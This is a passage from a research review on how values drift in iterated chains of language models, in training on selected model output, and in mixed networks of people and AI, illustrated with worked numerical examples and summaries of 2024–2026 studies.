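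By the strict measure, only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o drifted from the values they expressed in their first two conversations, compared with 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% for the smaller Gemma 4 E4B. But more than half of the characters had already failed to express their assigned values in those first two conversations. The share of characters with moderate positions on both scales fell from 19.8% of the assigned profiles to between 6.6% and 13.0% of the final ones. The share of traditional, security-minded characters rose from 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%.

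The drift measure was also lenient. It compared a character's first two conversations with its whole history, which included those two and averaged only about six conversations. Another model did the judging, and it may have counted ordinary worries about wages or water as a commitment to security.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models write their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, wrote one, tested it on copies of itself, and either revised it or declared it finished. Depending on the run, Stroganov gave the model no goal, told it to make itself better, or told it to make itself happier. Each model ran three times under each of these conditions, for 54 runs in total.

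Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, starting with the first version. In one run, GPT-4o wrote 101 versions and replaced roughly 30% of the distinct words each time, but kept these three values. Other values appeared and later disappeared. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later version dropped the vocabulary of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier one had included.

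Each model also had modest leanings of its own. The overlap in value words between final prompts averaged 0.59 for runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models, on a scale where 1 means identical. The rewriting did not improve the answers in any way that GPT-4o could detect. When GPT-4o compared answers written under successive versions of a prompt, without knowing which was which, it showed no reliable preference in any of 20 comparisons.

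### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree mostly because their measurements start at different points in the chain. Suppose a text begins at 30 on the earlier scale from kindness to honesty, the model's attractor is at 70, and each pass leaves 30% of the remaining distance to it. The text moves to 58, then 66.4, then 68.9. A researcher who compares the original with the first output finds a shift of 28 points, while one who compares the second output with the third finds a shift of 2.5 and might conclude that the model preserves values well.

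The real chains have roughly this shape. GPT-3 changed the values of texts in one pass, ChatGPT's biases appeared in its first summary, and the library story lost most of its detail within 20 passes. Atif and colleagues measured drift after the models had already replaced many of the assigned values. Stroganov's models began with an empty prompt, so they had no one else's values to replace. He also asked five of the models about their values directly. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's, so its chain had probably started near its attractor.

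Low drift can therefore mean either that a chain preserves values or that it has already reached its end point. Running chains from different starting points would distinguish the two, as it distinguished copying from a real prior in the coin task. If Stroganov had given some models an initial prompt that put loyalty above honesty, the later versions would have shown whether models return to honesty or only keep it once a model has written it down.

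The settings differed in other ways too. The simulated people had a persona to return to in every conversation, which acts like outside evidence and should reduce drift. GPT-3 had little of the tuning that later models received. The values also shifted in different directions, toward American views in GPT-3's summaries and toward tradition and security in the simulated conversations, so a model may have different attractors for different tasks.

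### Chains without people

The models' parameters stay fixed in these experiments, as they do in the chains of repeated guessing. The experiments therefore cannot show what would happen if developers trained a new model on the final texts, which could shift the attractor.

No person intervenes in these chains either. In ordinary use, someone might restore a missing qualification, object to a cheerful summary of a bad situation, or decide that a text isn't worth passing on. Texts rarely go through a hundred passes without a human reader, so the first few passes are more relevant to the value loop than the end point.

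Even a perfect measurement of a model's pull isn't enough to predict where a chain that alternates between models and people will settle. Suppose the model from the example, which has an attractor at 70 and keeps 30% of the distance at each pass, alternates with people whose prior mean is 30. The formula predicts that people will settle at 64.5 if they give what they read a weight of 0.9, but at 36 if they give it a weight of 0.2. A chain made up only of models would look the same in both cases.

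## Models trained on selected output of earlier models

Training changes the model itself, unlike a chain of prompts. If developers train a new version on an old version's answers, the old version's habits can reach every user, including people who never saw those answers. Developers seldom train on everything a model writes. They, their users or another model pick the better answers, and this selection can work against the model's prior.

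### Starting afresh or continuing

A developer can train each generation from the same original model, so only the text passes from one generation to the next. This is close to the chain in Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, where every learner starts with the same prior. The developer can instead keep training the latest version. Each generation's posterior then becomes the next generation's prior, and nothing pulls the model back toward the original.

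Suppose a model starts out 70% sure that kindness comes first. It repeatedly writes a piece of advice in line with its current beliefs and treats that advice as new evidence. As before, advice misleads one time in ten. On average the model's belief doesn't move, because it can't learn anything new from its own advice. But any single run drifts until the model is practically certain of one value. About 70% of runs end with kindness and 30% with honesty. If the model instead writes each piece as though the likelier value were certainly true, 90% of runs end with kindness. In both cases, continued training settles the model on one value, whereas chains that start afresh keep switching between the two.

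*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports a similar contrast in real models. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including mystical optimism and misanthropy, and trained successive models on their predecessors' output. Traits reliably grew stronger under continued training with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer of a pair and less likely to give the rejected one. When the researchers reset the model at every cycle, the traits persisted or faded. The researchers suggest that limiting continued training may be a good defence.

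### Why selection changes the theorem

The proof that a chain mirrors its learners' prior assumes that learners know how their data came about. A selection step can break this assumption.

Suppose each adviser in the earlier example writes two pieces of advice, and someone who enjoys bluntness passes on a blunt one if either is blunt. A kindness-first adviser now has a 19% chance of sending a blunt message, up from 10%. The learner doesn't know about the selection, so they read the message as before. In the long run, kindness falls from 70% of chains to 53%. If the selector chooses from six instead of two, kindness falls to 34%, even though every learner still starts out expecting kindness.

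A learner who knew about the selector would treat bluntness as weaker evidence of honesty, and the chain would return to 70%. Ordinary training does not correct for the selector. The model learns to write more answers like the selected ones, which is usually what the developers want.

### Imitation, interaction and transmission

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) builds selection into a theory of iterated learning for language models. Each generation goes through three phases. In the imitation phase, a new learner starts from the shared prior and updates it on its predecessor's data. In the interaction phase, the learner uses what it has learned, and feedback from people, another model or the task rules out some hypotheses. In the transmission phase, the learner picks the most probable remaining hypothesis and produces data for the next generation.

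Ren and colleagues argue that without the interaction phase, the chain concentrates on the hypothesis with the highest prior probability. The interaction phase filters out some hypotheses through feedback, and the chain then concentrates on one with a relatively high prior probability among those that remain. A slight preference can therefore become a near certainty, but a good filter can change which preference is amplified.

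The researchers overstate their result when they call this amplification guaranteed. Their learners always pick the most probable hypothesis, and whether such learners exaggerate their prior depends on how weak the evidence is.

The experiments show the same dependence. In one, models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku worked out which of five objects turned on a light, then produced examples from which the next copy had to infer the rule. The researchers called one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, which made the models expect that the screen did not turn on the light. When the examples were weak evidence, this expectation became almost certain at five of the six strengths the researchers tried. Stronger evidence limited its growth.

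They then checked the model's rule in each generation against the eight original examples. These results are for an older version of GPT-3.5:

| Who checked the rule | Original examples the final rule explained | Runs in which the final rule had the screen off | Runs in which it had the screen off and explained all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.8 of 8 | 70% | 15% |
| The model itself | 7.0 of 8 | 40% | 20% |
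| An outside program | 7.7 of 8 | 80% | 45% |

The outside check made the rules much more accurate but didn't remove the bias, because rules with and without the bias could explain all the examples. In this study, the researchers wanted the bias to survive. In the value loop, raters who check answers for accuracy could likewise fail to remove a moral leaning if both sides of the moral question fit the facts.

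In another task, a model invented acronyms and learned from its own earlier inventions. It tended to produce acronyms that spell common words. When four of the 20 starting examples were common words, their share rose from 20% to 94% without a filter, but only to 25% when the researchers passed on only uncommon words. Across five starting mixtures, this filter mostly kept the share of common words near its initial level and lowered it only once. Such a filter may have to stay in place indefinitely just to keep a model's bias from growing.

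These two tasks used prompts, but the researchers also trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on its own answers. Another model ranked the answers for helpfulness. The answers grew longer with each round. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth and kept the answers helpful, but demanding extreme brevity made them much less helpful.

### When a trend reverses

According to Ren and colleagues, a bias grows steadily from one generation to the next. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested a wider range of effects by training models on ordinary text. A model wrote 50,000 passages, the researchers trained the original model on them, and the newly trained model wrote the next 50,000. They did this for ten generations with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

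Some changes continued in one direction across generations. With Llama 2 7B, irregular English verb forms became 43% less common, as the models wrote forms like "wringed" instead of "wrung". Grammatical constructions that depend on a speaker's purpose, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, while purely structural ones lasted almost nine.

The researchers also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Human writing scored 0.43. Llama 2 7B's text scored 0.41 at first, rose to 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A researcher who stopped after three generations would have concluded that training on a model's own text made its language more orderly.

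Even when the starting text was artificially regular, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33, so cleaning up messy human writing cannot fully explain the initial rise. The two starting texts led to almost the same score after ten generations, as one would expect if the model's prior determined the end point.

Discarding the worst 30% of passages made a difference, with a score of 0.48 after ten generations, while discarding a random 30% made almost none. A larger model picked out the worst passages by judging whether a reader could recover each passage's information, whether its statements were consistent, and whether its meaning survived a summary. Irregular verbs still declined by 15%, since readers can understand "wringed". If values behave similarly, a filter will preserve the distinctions its criteria depend on and let others fade. The experiment measured only language,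 mostly in English.

### Forecasting one round of selection

In 2026, a five-week project tested whether one can forecast how selection will change a value in two small models, with about 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researcher first trained each model to favour risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher then used new prompts to measure how far the value had moved. For gambling, the measure was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For code, it was a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure the model's self-described coding habits were.

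The forecast needs two measurements. Spread is the standard deviation of the six answers' scores on the value. Agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences, from −1 to 1. The expected difference between the answers the judge keeps and the whole set is

change = spread × agreement

This method could be applied to honesty, where 0 means an answer spares feelings and 1 means it tells the truth. A model's six answers score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, with an average of 0.5 and a spread of about 0.22. The judge favors honesty but also considers style, so agreement is 0.5. The forecast is a rise of 0.11, to 0.61. If the judge keeps the answers that score 0.4 and 0.8, their average is 0.60, and the model should score close to that after training.

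The formula needs no further factor because, in a normal distribution, the best two of six answers average about one standard deviation above the mean. If a judge kept only the best answer, the change would be about a third larger.

Using only measurements from the first round, the researcher forecast the final values with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. That baseline is easy to beat when values move as far as they did here. The advantage was smaller over a single round, where using the average score of the kept answers to predict the model's next value gave an error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change.

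Most of the remaining error came from changes in agreement. As training changed the answers, it also changed how closely the judge's preferences tracked the value. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, this was enough to make the value rise in some runs and fall in others.

The researcher also tried to redirect two runs. In one, the answers had become so alike that the judge had little to choose from, and adding answers from the original model allowed the value to change again. In the other, a judge that always preferred the safer option reversed a strong preference for gambling. Each intervention was tried in only one run, and the project covers only two traits over a few rounds.

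The formula also shows that a model's prior still matters under selection, because it determines which answers the judge can choose from. If all six answers spare the user's feelings equally, the spread is zero, and even a judge who cares only about honesty can't change the model.

### An owner and a public

In practice, several parties select among a model's answers. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, analysed a loop with two such parties. A model's owner chooses which answers to train on, the public chooses which of the new model's answers to share, and the shared answers join the pool for the next round. Both choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, under which an answer's chance of selection is proportional to *e*^*r*, where *r* is how much the chooser likes it.

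The theory assumes that neither side's preferences ever change, that training reproduces the selected answers perfectly, and that the original human data eventually make up a negligible share of the pool. Where the loop settles then depends on how far the two sides' favourite answers overlap:

- If both sides have the same favourites, everything else disappears exponentially fast. The shared favourites keep their original proportions, and if there is only one, the model ends up giving only that answer.
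- If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. An answer that one side loves and the other merely tolerates disappears.
- If they share no favourites, the owner's survive, and among these the public's choices decide which remain.

The model's answers could therefore lose variety even if a company and its users agreed completely. If both slightly preferred kindness to honesty, the model would eventually stop giving bluntly honest answers, even though neither had wanted to get rid of them.

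Falahati and colleagues also proved that, when the owner's and the public's favourites differ, no process of this kind can do all three of these things: preserve some of what only the owner favours and some of what only the public favours, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting point. In the regimes they studied, the process never does the first.

The owner's advantage in the third regime depends on how the public's choices re-enter training. In the paper's simplified equation, the next model matches what the owner kept. If the owner can instead choose only from what the public has kept, and both choose from very large pools, each round multiplies an answer's share by *e* raised to the sum of the owner's and the public's scores for it, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

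If the owner scores cautious, balanced and blunt answers at 1, 0.6 and 0, and the public scores them at 0, 0.6 and 1, the paper's theorem predicts that only cautious answers survive. In the alternative version, balanced answers win because their two scores add up to 1.2, while those of each other type add up to 1. Balanced answers grow from a third of all answers to 38% after one round, 79% after ten and 96% after twenty. The side with stronger preferences has more influence in this version, much as stubborn learners did in mixed chains.

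The paper's test with a language model doesn't show which version is more realistic. The paper trained GPT-2 for an owner and a public who wanted answers of different lengths, and when the two disagreed, answers settled at around four words. But it gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so it is unclear whether the result favours the owner.

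This theory also assumes that the public has a single set of preferences. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) drops that assumption and proves that a measure of expected reward still rises each round when raters disagree. Expected reward is an average, so it can rise even if the model stops producing anything a minority prefers.

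### How careful selection can backfire

Ferbach and colleagues proved that people's selections steadily bring a single model closer to their preferences. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on this proof and shows that the result can fail when two models train on each other's output. Adding more human-selected data for one model can then leave that model further from what its users want.

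A made-up example shows how. People select model A's answers for honesty, and the answers they choose also happen to be colder. In each round, selection alone would raise A's honesty by 1 point and lower its warmth by 1. Model B rewrites A's text, and A trains partly on the result. When the text is cold, B softens it by leaving out painful facts. In the next round, A therefore keeps half its change in warmth, while its honesty shifts by 0.8 times that change:

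honesty = 1 + 0.8 × previous warmth

warmth = −1 + 0.5 × previous warmth

A's honesty starts at 0, rises to 1 in the first round, falls to 0.2 in the second and −0.2 in the third, and settles at −0.6. The model ends up less honest than it started, even though people selected for honesty in every round. A developer who measured only the first round would have concluded that the selection worked.

Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example with a similar reversal, but its numbers would make the two models swing further apart each round instead of settling. Their image experiment is better evidence. The first model's curators preferred warm colours, and the second's preferred cool ones. Raising the share of selected data in the first model's training from 50% to 60% moved its images closer to its curators' taste when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but further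 away in a setting with more borrowed data.

The theory guarantees that the two models will settle if enough of their training data is real. But a company that trains a language model on text from the open web may not know how much of that text came from a competitor's model, or what that competitor's users were selecting for.

### When the selectors change too

In the work described so far, the people who select outputs have fixed preferences. In the value loop, they also read what the model writes, which can change their preferences. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study a model whose users' preferences move toward its output after every round. They proved that if the model trains only on answers that users select, it can lock in any answer that starts with a large enough advantage, and users' preferences lock onto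 that answer too. If enough training data comes from a fixed reference source, a form of outside evidence, the model and its users reach the same end point wherever they started.

In the main experiment, about 10% of an image model's pictures initially showed aeroplanes. Simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes raised this share above 95% in 20 rounds, while users who preferred cats filled the output with cats. When 90% of each round's data came from an evenly mixed reference set, the output stayed almost evenly mixed in both cases.

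The experiment provides less evidence about changing preferences than its design suggests. Users moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round, so selection by nearly constant preferences caused most of the lock-in. With the experiment's settings, the proof guarantees stability only if fewer than one example in ten billion is synthetic, but the model remained stable when one in ten was.

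Reference data also give whoever chooses them influence over the model's output. Wei and colleagues designed a reference set to keep each of four kinds of picture above 8% of the output, and all four stayed above that level even though synthetic images made up 67% of the training data. A company could use the same method to preserve minority moral views in a model's answers, or to preserve the company's own views.

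On the earlier scale from kindness at 0 to honesty at 100, a model starts at 70 and people start at 30. In each round, selection moves the model 20% of the way toward what people currently prefer. If people's preferences never change, the model ends up at 30 and loses its original leaning. If reading the model's answers moves people 5% of the way toward it in each round, both settle at 38. If people move 20% of the way, both settle at 50, and if they move 60%, both settle at 60.

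In every case, the model ends up giving people exactly what they prefer at that point. A company that asked users whether they liked the answers would see the same success at 60 as at 30. It would need to know what users preferred before they started using the model to notice the difference.

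## Networks in which people and models take turns

Much of the theory of the value loop represents people with equations. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, real people and language models filled positions in the same network or chain and reworked each other's stories, opinions and invented words. These experiments can show whether a mixed group's output falls between what people and models would each produce alone, though none of them tested how moral values are passed on.

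The formula for an alternating chain predicts that it will. The same reasoning covers a network in which chance decides who fills each position. If people fill a share *p* of the positions, the average position is

[*p*(1 − *w*H) × people's prior + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*M) × model's prior] / [*p*(1 − *w*H) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*M)]

Each group's influence on the network's average is its share of the positions multiplied by the weight it puts on its own prior. In the earlier example, people put a weight of 0.1 on their prior of 30, and the model puts a weight of 0.5 on its prior of 70. If people and models each hold half the positions, the network averages 63. If models hold only one position in ten, it still averages 44, because they have more than a third of the total influence.

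The average stays between 30 and 70 whatever the weights. Yet some mixed networks have ended outside the range of networks made up only of people or only of models.

### A story about a lost key

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) placed participants on a five-by-five grid. In each of 25 rounds, a new participant at every position read stories from neighbouring positions, chose one and elaborated on it. Every grid began with the same story, in which John can't find his front-door key, gives up, and then hears his cat playing with it inside.

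One grid contained only people, one contained only GPT-4o, and one mixed the two. In all, 879 people took part. The paper describes the mixed grid as half and half, but the reported counts of participants and model calls imply that people took about 41% of the turns in that grid.

A separate group of people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's stories averaged 3.57, the human grid's 2.48 and the mixed grid's 2.33. But the mixed grid's ratings rose by 0.26 between the first rounds and the last, while the human grid's did not improve.

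The researchers measured diversity by how little the stories' wording overlapped. GPT-4o's stories were the most diverse at first but became slightly more alike. Diversity in the mixed grid started near the human level, rose by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and finished higher than in the human-only and GPT-4o-only grids.

The change in content fits the idea of an attractor. GPT-4o's stories soon dropped John and his key and settled on cosmic themes, and words such as "celestial" and "dreams" persisted from round to round. In the human grid, "John", "cat" and "keys" remained to the end. People in the mixed grid wrote stories whose vocabulary lay between the two, as a weighted average would predict.

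The mixed grid's high diversity is consistent with the formula, because diversity measures how much stories differ from each other, not where they fall on a scale. Suppose two stories by people differ by 0.82 on average, two by models differ by 0.87, and a person's story differs from a model's by 0.95. In an equal mixture, half of all pairs contain one story of each kind, so the average difference is about 0.90, higher than in either group alone. Similarly, a society could look morally diverse because its people mostly put kindness first and its models mostly put honesty first, even if neither group had become more varied.

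Telling these cases apart requires looking at people's contributions separately. A larger follow-up, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, did so with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents. People in mixed networks wrote substantially more diverse stories than people who saw only other people's work, so pooling two unlike groups can't explain the whole effect. The mixed networks also achieved high creativity. The poor ratings in the first experiment may have been peculiar to one grid, since its 625 turns per condition equal one grid running for 25 rounds. In *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies*, a 2026 conference abstract, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues likewise report that people became more creative in mixed networks and that the models' output stayed more diverse.

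### Opinions about red meat

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) used a similar grid to study opinions, which are closer to values. The researchers filled the grid with statements on both sides of whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease, for example 14 for yes and 11 for no. Over eight rounds, participants chose a neighbour's statement and rewrote it. The researchers chose Grok-4-Fast as the model partly because it already takes part in conversations on a social media platform.

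The researchers measured polarisation as the variance of opinions, counting each yes as 1, each neutral statement as 0 and each no as −1. An even split between yes and no scores 1, and complete agreement scores 0. Each grid started with 14 statements on one side and 11 on the other, which scores 0.99. The human grid finished at 0.45, the Grok grids at an average of 0.36, and the mixed grid at 0.20. Neighbours also agreed most in the mixed grid, where the correlation between a participant's opinion and their neighbours' average was 0.61, compared with 0.33 in the Grok grids and 0.13 in the human grid.

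Simply pooling the two groups' opinions can't produce this result. The pooled variance would be at least the weighted average of the groups' separate variances, which here would lie between 0.36 and 0.45. Either people and Grok changed what they passed to each other, or the mixed grid's score was due to chance.

The difference of 0.25 between the human grid and the mixed grid could well be due to chance, because Gaubert and colleagues ran each grid only once. They ran the Grok grid 21 times, and their statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. If the other grids vary as much, two runs of the same kind would differ by 0.25 or more about half the time. They call their results preliminary and plan more runs.

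The low score also has a drawback, because the statements denying that red meat causes these diseases disappeared from the mixed grid. Once one side has gone, polarisation can't exceed 0.25, however the remaining participants divide between yes and neutral. A score of 0.20 on a grid of 25 would mean 18 participants in one group and seven in the other. If the subject were honesty and kindness, a network could get the same score after losing everyone who defended honesty. For red meat the loss may have been reasonable, since medical evidence bears on the question and Grok's statements often cited bodies such as the World Health Organization.

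The experiment also did not measure what participants believed. The instructions told them to pick the answer "this group would most likely agree with" and then to revise it to reflect the group's views. Someone who thought red meat was harmless could follow these instructions faithfully by writing that it causes cancer. When the researchers told Grok to give its own opinion instead, polarisation ended at 0.57 rather than 0.36. Changing the instruction made nearly as much difference as replacing half the people with Grok appeared to.

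### Which turn the person takes

People and models had random positions on the grids. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* reports a more controlled design with 333 people and GPT-4 Turbo, which was an old model when the paper appeared in October 2026. Each story went through six turns: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Some chains had only people, some had only models, and in the rest people had one role and models did the others.

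Raters judged the models' stories more creative than people's, at 5.10 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale. But stories from different all-model chains given the same prompt were much more alike in meaning than people's. Diversity was 0.19 for the models and 0.53 for people, where 0 means identical.

If only the number of human turns mattered, a weighted average would put diversity at about 0.25 when people wrote the plan or the draft, and at 0.30 when they took both reviews or both revisions. The actual results depended much more on the role:

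| Role given to people | Human turns out of six | Diversity expected from turns alone | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Drafting | 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Revising | 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Human revision preserved the most diversity because no model rewrote the text afterwards, but its small advantage over planning could be due to chance. Stories with human revisers had the lowest creativity ratings of the four groups, at 4.54, although the differences between roles were not statistically reliable. The researchers conclude that planning gives the best balance.

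The first versions were about equally diverse whether a person had written the plan or the draft. Two rounds of revision by models then removed about a tenth of that diversity when a person had written the plan, but about a fifth when a person had written the draft. This may be because the models mostly reworded a story and left its plot alone. In the chains made up only of people or only of models, another model classified 44% of the models' changes as paraphrases. People more often deleted parts of a story or gave them a new function.

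Reviewers had almost no effect on diversity, apparently because the models that revised the stories seldom used their suggestions. This suggests that in the conversation route of the value loop, a person who states her aims before a model writes, or edits its answer before passing it on, may keep more of her own position than one who only comments on the answer. Preference training differs because people's judgements do change the model.

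The paper describes its comparison of people and models as consistent with that of Shiiku and colleagues, but the two studies had different results on diversity. On the first grids, people's stories were the most alike. The most likely reason is that everyone there began with John and his key, and people kept them. In the writing chains, each planner could invent a new plot from an open prompt. Also, one study compared the stories' wording and the other compared their meaning.

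This disagreement makes it risky to assume that people or models have fixed habits. In their review of such work, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) write that people preserve what they receive while models discard it in search of new material. That describes the grids well, but in the writing chains the models preserved the plot and people changed it. How much weight a model gives to what it receives may therefore depend as much on its instructions as on the model itself. The chains that rephrased or continued texts also suggested this.

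### A language made by a person and a model

In the grids and writing chains, a person usually contributed once and left. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) studied pairs who adapted to each other over four rounds. Each participant learned made-up words, such as "watopo", for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. Partners then took turns naming a picture so that the other could pick it out of four, and they could change the words as they went. The study included 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of Llama 3 70B agents and 15 pairs of one person and one agent.

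Pairs of people and pairs of models developed different kinds of language. When people named all 27 pictures at the end, 84% of their words were unique, compared with 62% for the models, which often used one word for several pictures. The models' words were also longer and followed a stricter order. The languages of mixed pairs fell roughly between the two, but were much closer to people's on most of these measures.

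Memory probably explains much of this. After training, people reproduced only about 10% of the words exactly, while the model had its whole vocabulary in its prompt. The model could therefore adopt any system a person remembered, while people were limited to systems that were easy enough to remember. In the formula's terms, people were the stubborn learners, though not out of conviction. A model trained to be honest would presumably yield less on honesty than on the word for two green circles.

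The mixed pairs did fall outside the range on one measure, how often partners understood each other. They succeeded about 66% of the time and finished below both kinds of pure pair, while pairs of people had reached 80% by the last round. Success in this game depends on how well two partners' habits fit together, so two learners who would each do well with their own kind can do worse with each other. The researchers think longer interaction might have closed the gap.

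### Why a mixture can end outside the range

One reason is selection, which the formula leaves out. Participants on the grids chose among several neighbours' contributions. If people tend to pick the models' boldest stories and models tend to elaborate the stories people have kept coherent, the stories that get passed on may be unlike anything either group would have produced alone.

Selection matters more when the selector can tell good from bad. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had either a person or GPT-5 direct a separate copy of GPT-5 as it wrote code to draw an animal. In each of 15 rounds, the director chose the better of the last two drawings and then gave an instruction for improving it. Without this choice, chains led by people ended with clearly worse drawings, while chains led by GPT-5 ended with drawings about as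 good as before. When GPT-5 judged the drawings, it also did not rate those from human-led chains higher, although they were better.

People's choices can also reduce the variety of what people and models produce together. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study of 130,882 lineages of images on Artbreeder, a website where people choose AI-generated pictures and remix them. Users preferred to start from simpler, less novel images, even though novel ones led to more popular remixes. The lineages drifted toward recurring themes.

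People and models may also have complementary habits. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, tested this with a game in which players try to find a hidden word and learn how close in meaning each guess is. In each of ten rounds, a player made ten guesses, and only the best went to the next player. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played only with copies of itself, it searched close to the guess it received in 99% of rounds, even when that guess was poor. People were more willing to search elsewhere. Mixed groups scored higher on average than groups of only people or only models. The model scored much better when it received guesses from people, while people's own scores hardly changed.

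This game had a score that everyone accepted, and the computer always passed on the highest-scoring guess. A group could therefore combine people's wide search with the model's close search and discard the failures of both. Most moral questions have no such score. The mixed groups' advantage was also mainly speed, because all-human groups had caught up by the last two rounds.

Random noise could have a similar effect by dislodging a group from a poor solution. In an older experiment that Youngblood and colleagues describe, simple bots that sometimes acted at random helped people solve a coordination problem, provided the noise was small and the bots had central positions. But noise doesn't explain the result in the word game, because Gemini's scores did not improve when Li and colleagues made its guesses more random. Combining Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the average score from about 65 to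 73, well below the 88 that people and Gemini reached together. Gemini did better with a partner whose habits were different, and GPT-5.1's habits were only slightly different.

Chance remains the simplest explanation for the red-meat grid, but it is less plausible for the diversity of the stories, which appeared again in the larger follow-up.

Mixing doesn't always beat the average, either. Hu and colleagues also ran drawing chains in which people took three-quarters, half or a quarter of the turns. Their figures imply final ratings of about 2.69 for chains led only by people and 1.68 for chains led only by GPT-5. All the mixtures fell inside that range, but below the average weighted by turns:

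| Turns taken by people | Average weighted by turns | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.44 | 2.23 |
| 50% | 2.19 | 2.02 |
| 25% | 1.93 | 1.85 |

In the formula for a mixed network, these figures would mean that each GPT-5 turn had roughly twice the influence of a human turn. The comparison is loose because the quality of a drawing is not a prior. A natural explanation for the difference is that one bad instruction can undo the work of several good ones. Similarly, several people might keep the exceptions in a carefully qualified moral position, and a single summary could then remove them for everyone later in the chain.

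### A mixed chain that passes on values

The red-meat grid comes closest to testing the value loop. To address its weaknesses, researchers would have to ask participants for their own views and measure decisions as well as wording.

Each participant could read three pieces of advice from the previous one, all about situations in which the truth would hurt a friend, then decide privately what to do in ten new situations and write three pieces of advice for the next participant. The percentage of decisions in favour of telling the truth would give each participant's position, from 0 to 100. As in the test for copying, half the chains should start with blunt advice and half with tactful advice.

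Before running any chains, the researchers would measure a prior and a weight for people and for the model. The invented figures from the counsellor example are a prior of 40 and a weight of 0.6 for people, and a prior of 64 and a weight of 0.3 for the model. With these figures, the formula predicts an average of 49 when models take a quarter of the turns, 55 when they take half, and 60 when they take three-quarters. An average of 75 would contradict the formula whatever the weights, because the predicted average always lies between the two priors, 40 and 64.

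Each possible explanation then needs its own test. To measure the effect of selection, the researchers could let participants in some networks choose which neighbour's advice to use, while a computer chooses at random in others. To check for noise, they could replace some of the advice in human chains with randomly drawn human advice. They could also combine two different models in a chain to test whether any partner that differs from a model has the same effect as a person.

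Researchers should also tell people in half the chains which advice came from an AI. In the story, opinion and guessing experiments, researchers did not tell participants this, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues told everyone that their partner was human. In ordinary life, people usually know when they are talking to a model, and Youngblood and colleagues cite evidence that merely believing an associate is an AI can make people conform more.

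If grids vary as much as the Grok grids did, the experiment would need about 23 human grids and 23 mixed ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 in polarisation. At 200 people for each human grid and 100 for each mixed one, that comes to 6,900 people. Simple chains need fewer people. A hundred human chains of ten turns need 1,000, and a hundred chains in which people take half the turns need 500.

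Finally, the researchers should report people's and models' decisions separately. In the half-and-half case above, the formula puts people at 49 and models at 61, for an average of 55. If neither group influenced the other, people would stay at 40 and models at 64, for an average of 52. The overall average differs by only three points between these two cases, although the people's average differs by nine.

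## What people take from an AI and pass on to others

A model's leaning can spread through the value loop only if people absorb some of it and then pass it on. Either step can happen without the other. A woman may come to share a model's view of honesty and never mention it, or she may forward its answer to her sister without believing it. The formula for an alternating chain leaves out this difference because it assumes people pass on exactly the position they hold.

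### A small bias that came back larger

The clearest evidence that people absorb an AI's bias comes from judgements about faces. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and the network classified 65% of 300 new sets as "more sad".

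The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If a picture doesn't help predict people's answers, the best guess is always the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this with artificial labels. When the labels were accurate except for a 3-point bias toward "more sad", the network's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were random except for the same bias, the network classified every set as "more sad". People's judgements of moral advice are probably inconsistent too, so a model trained on them could turn a slight majority for kindness into a large one.

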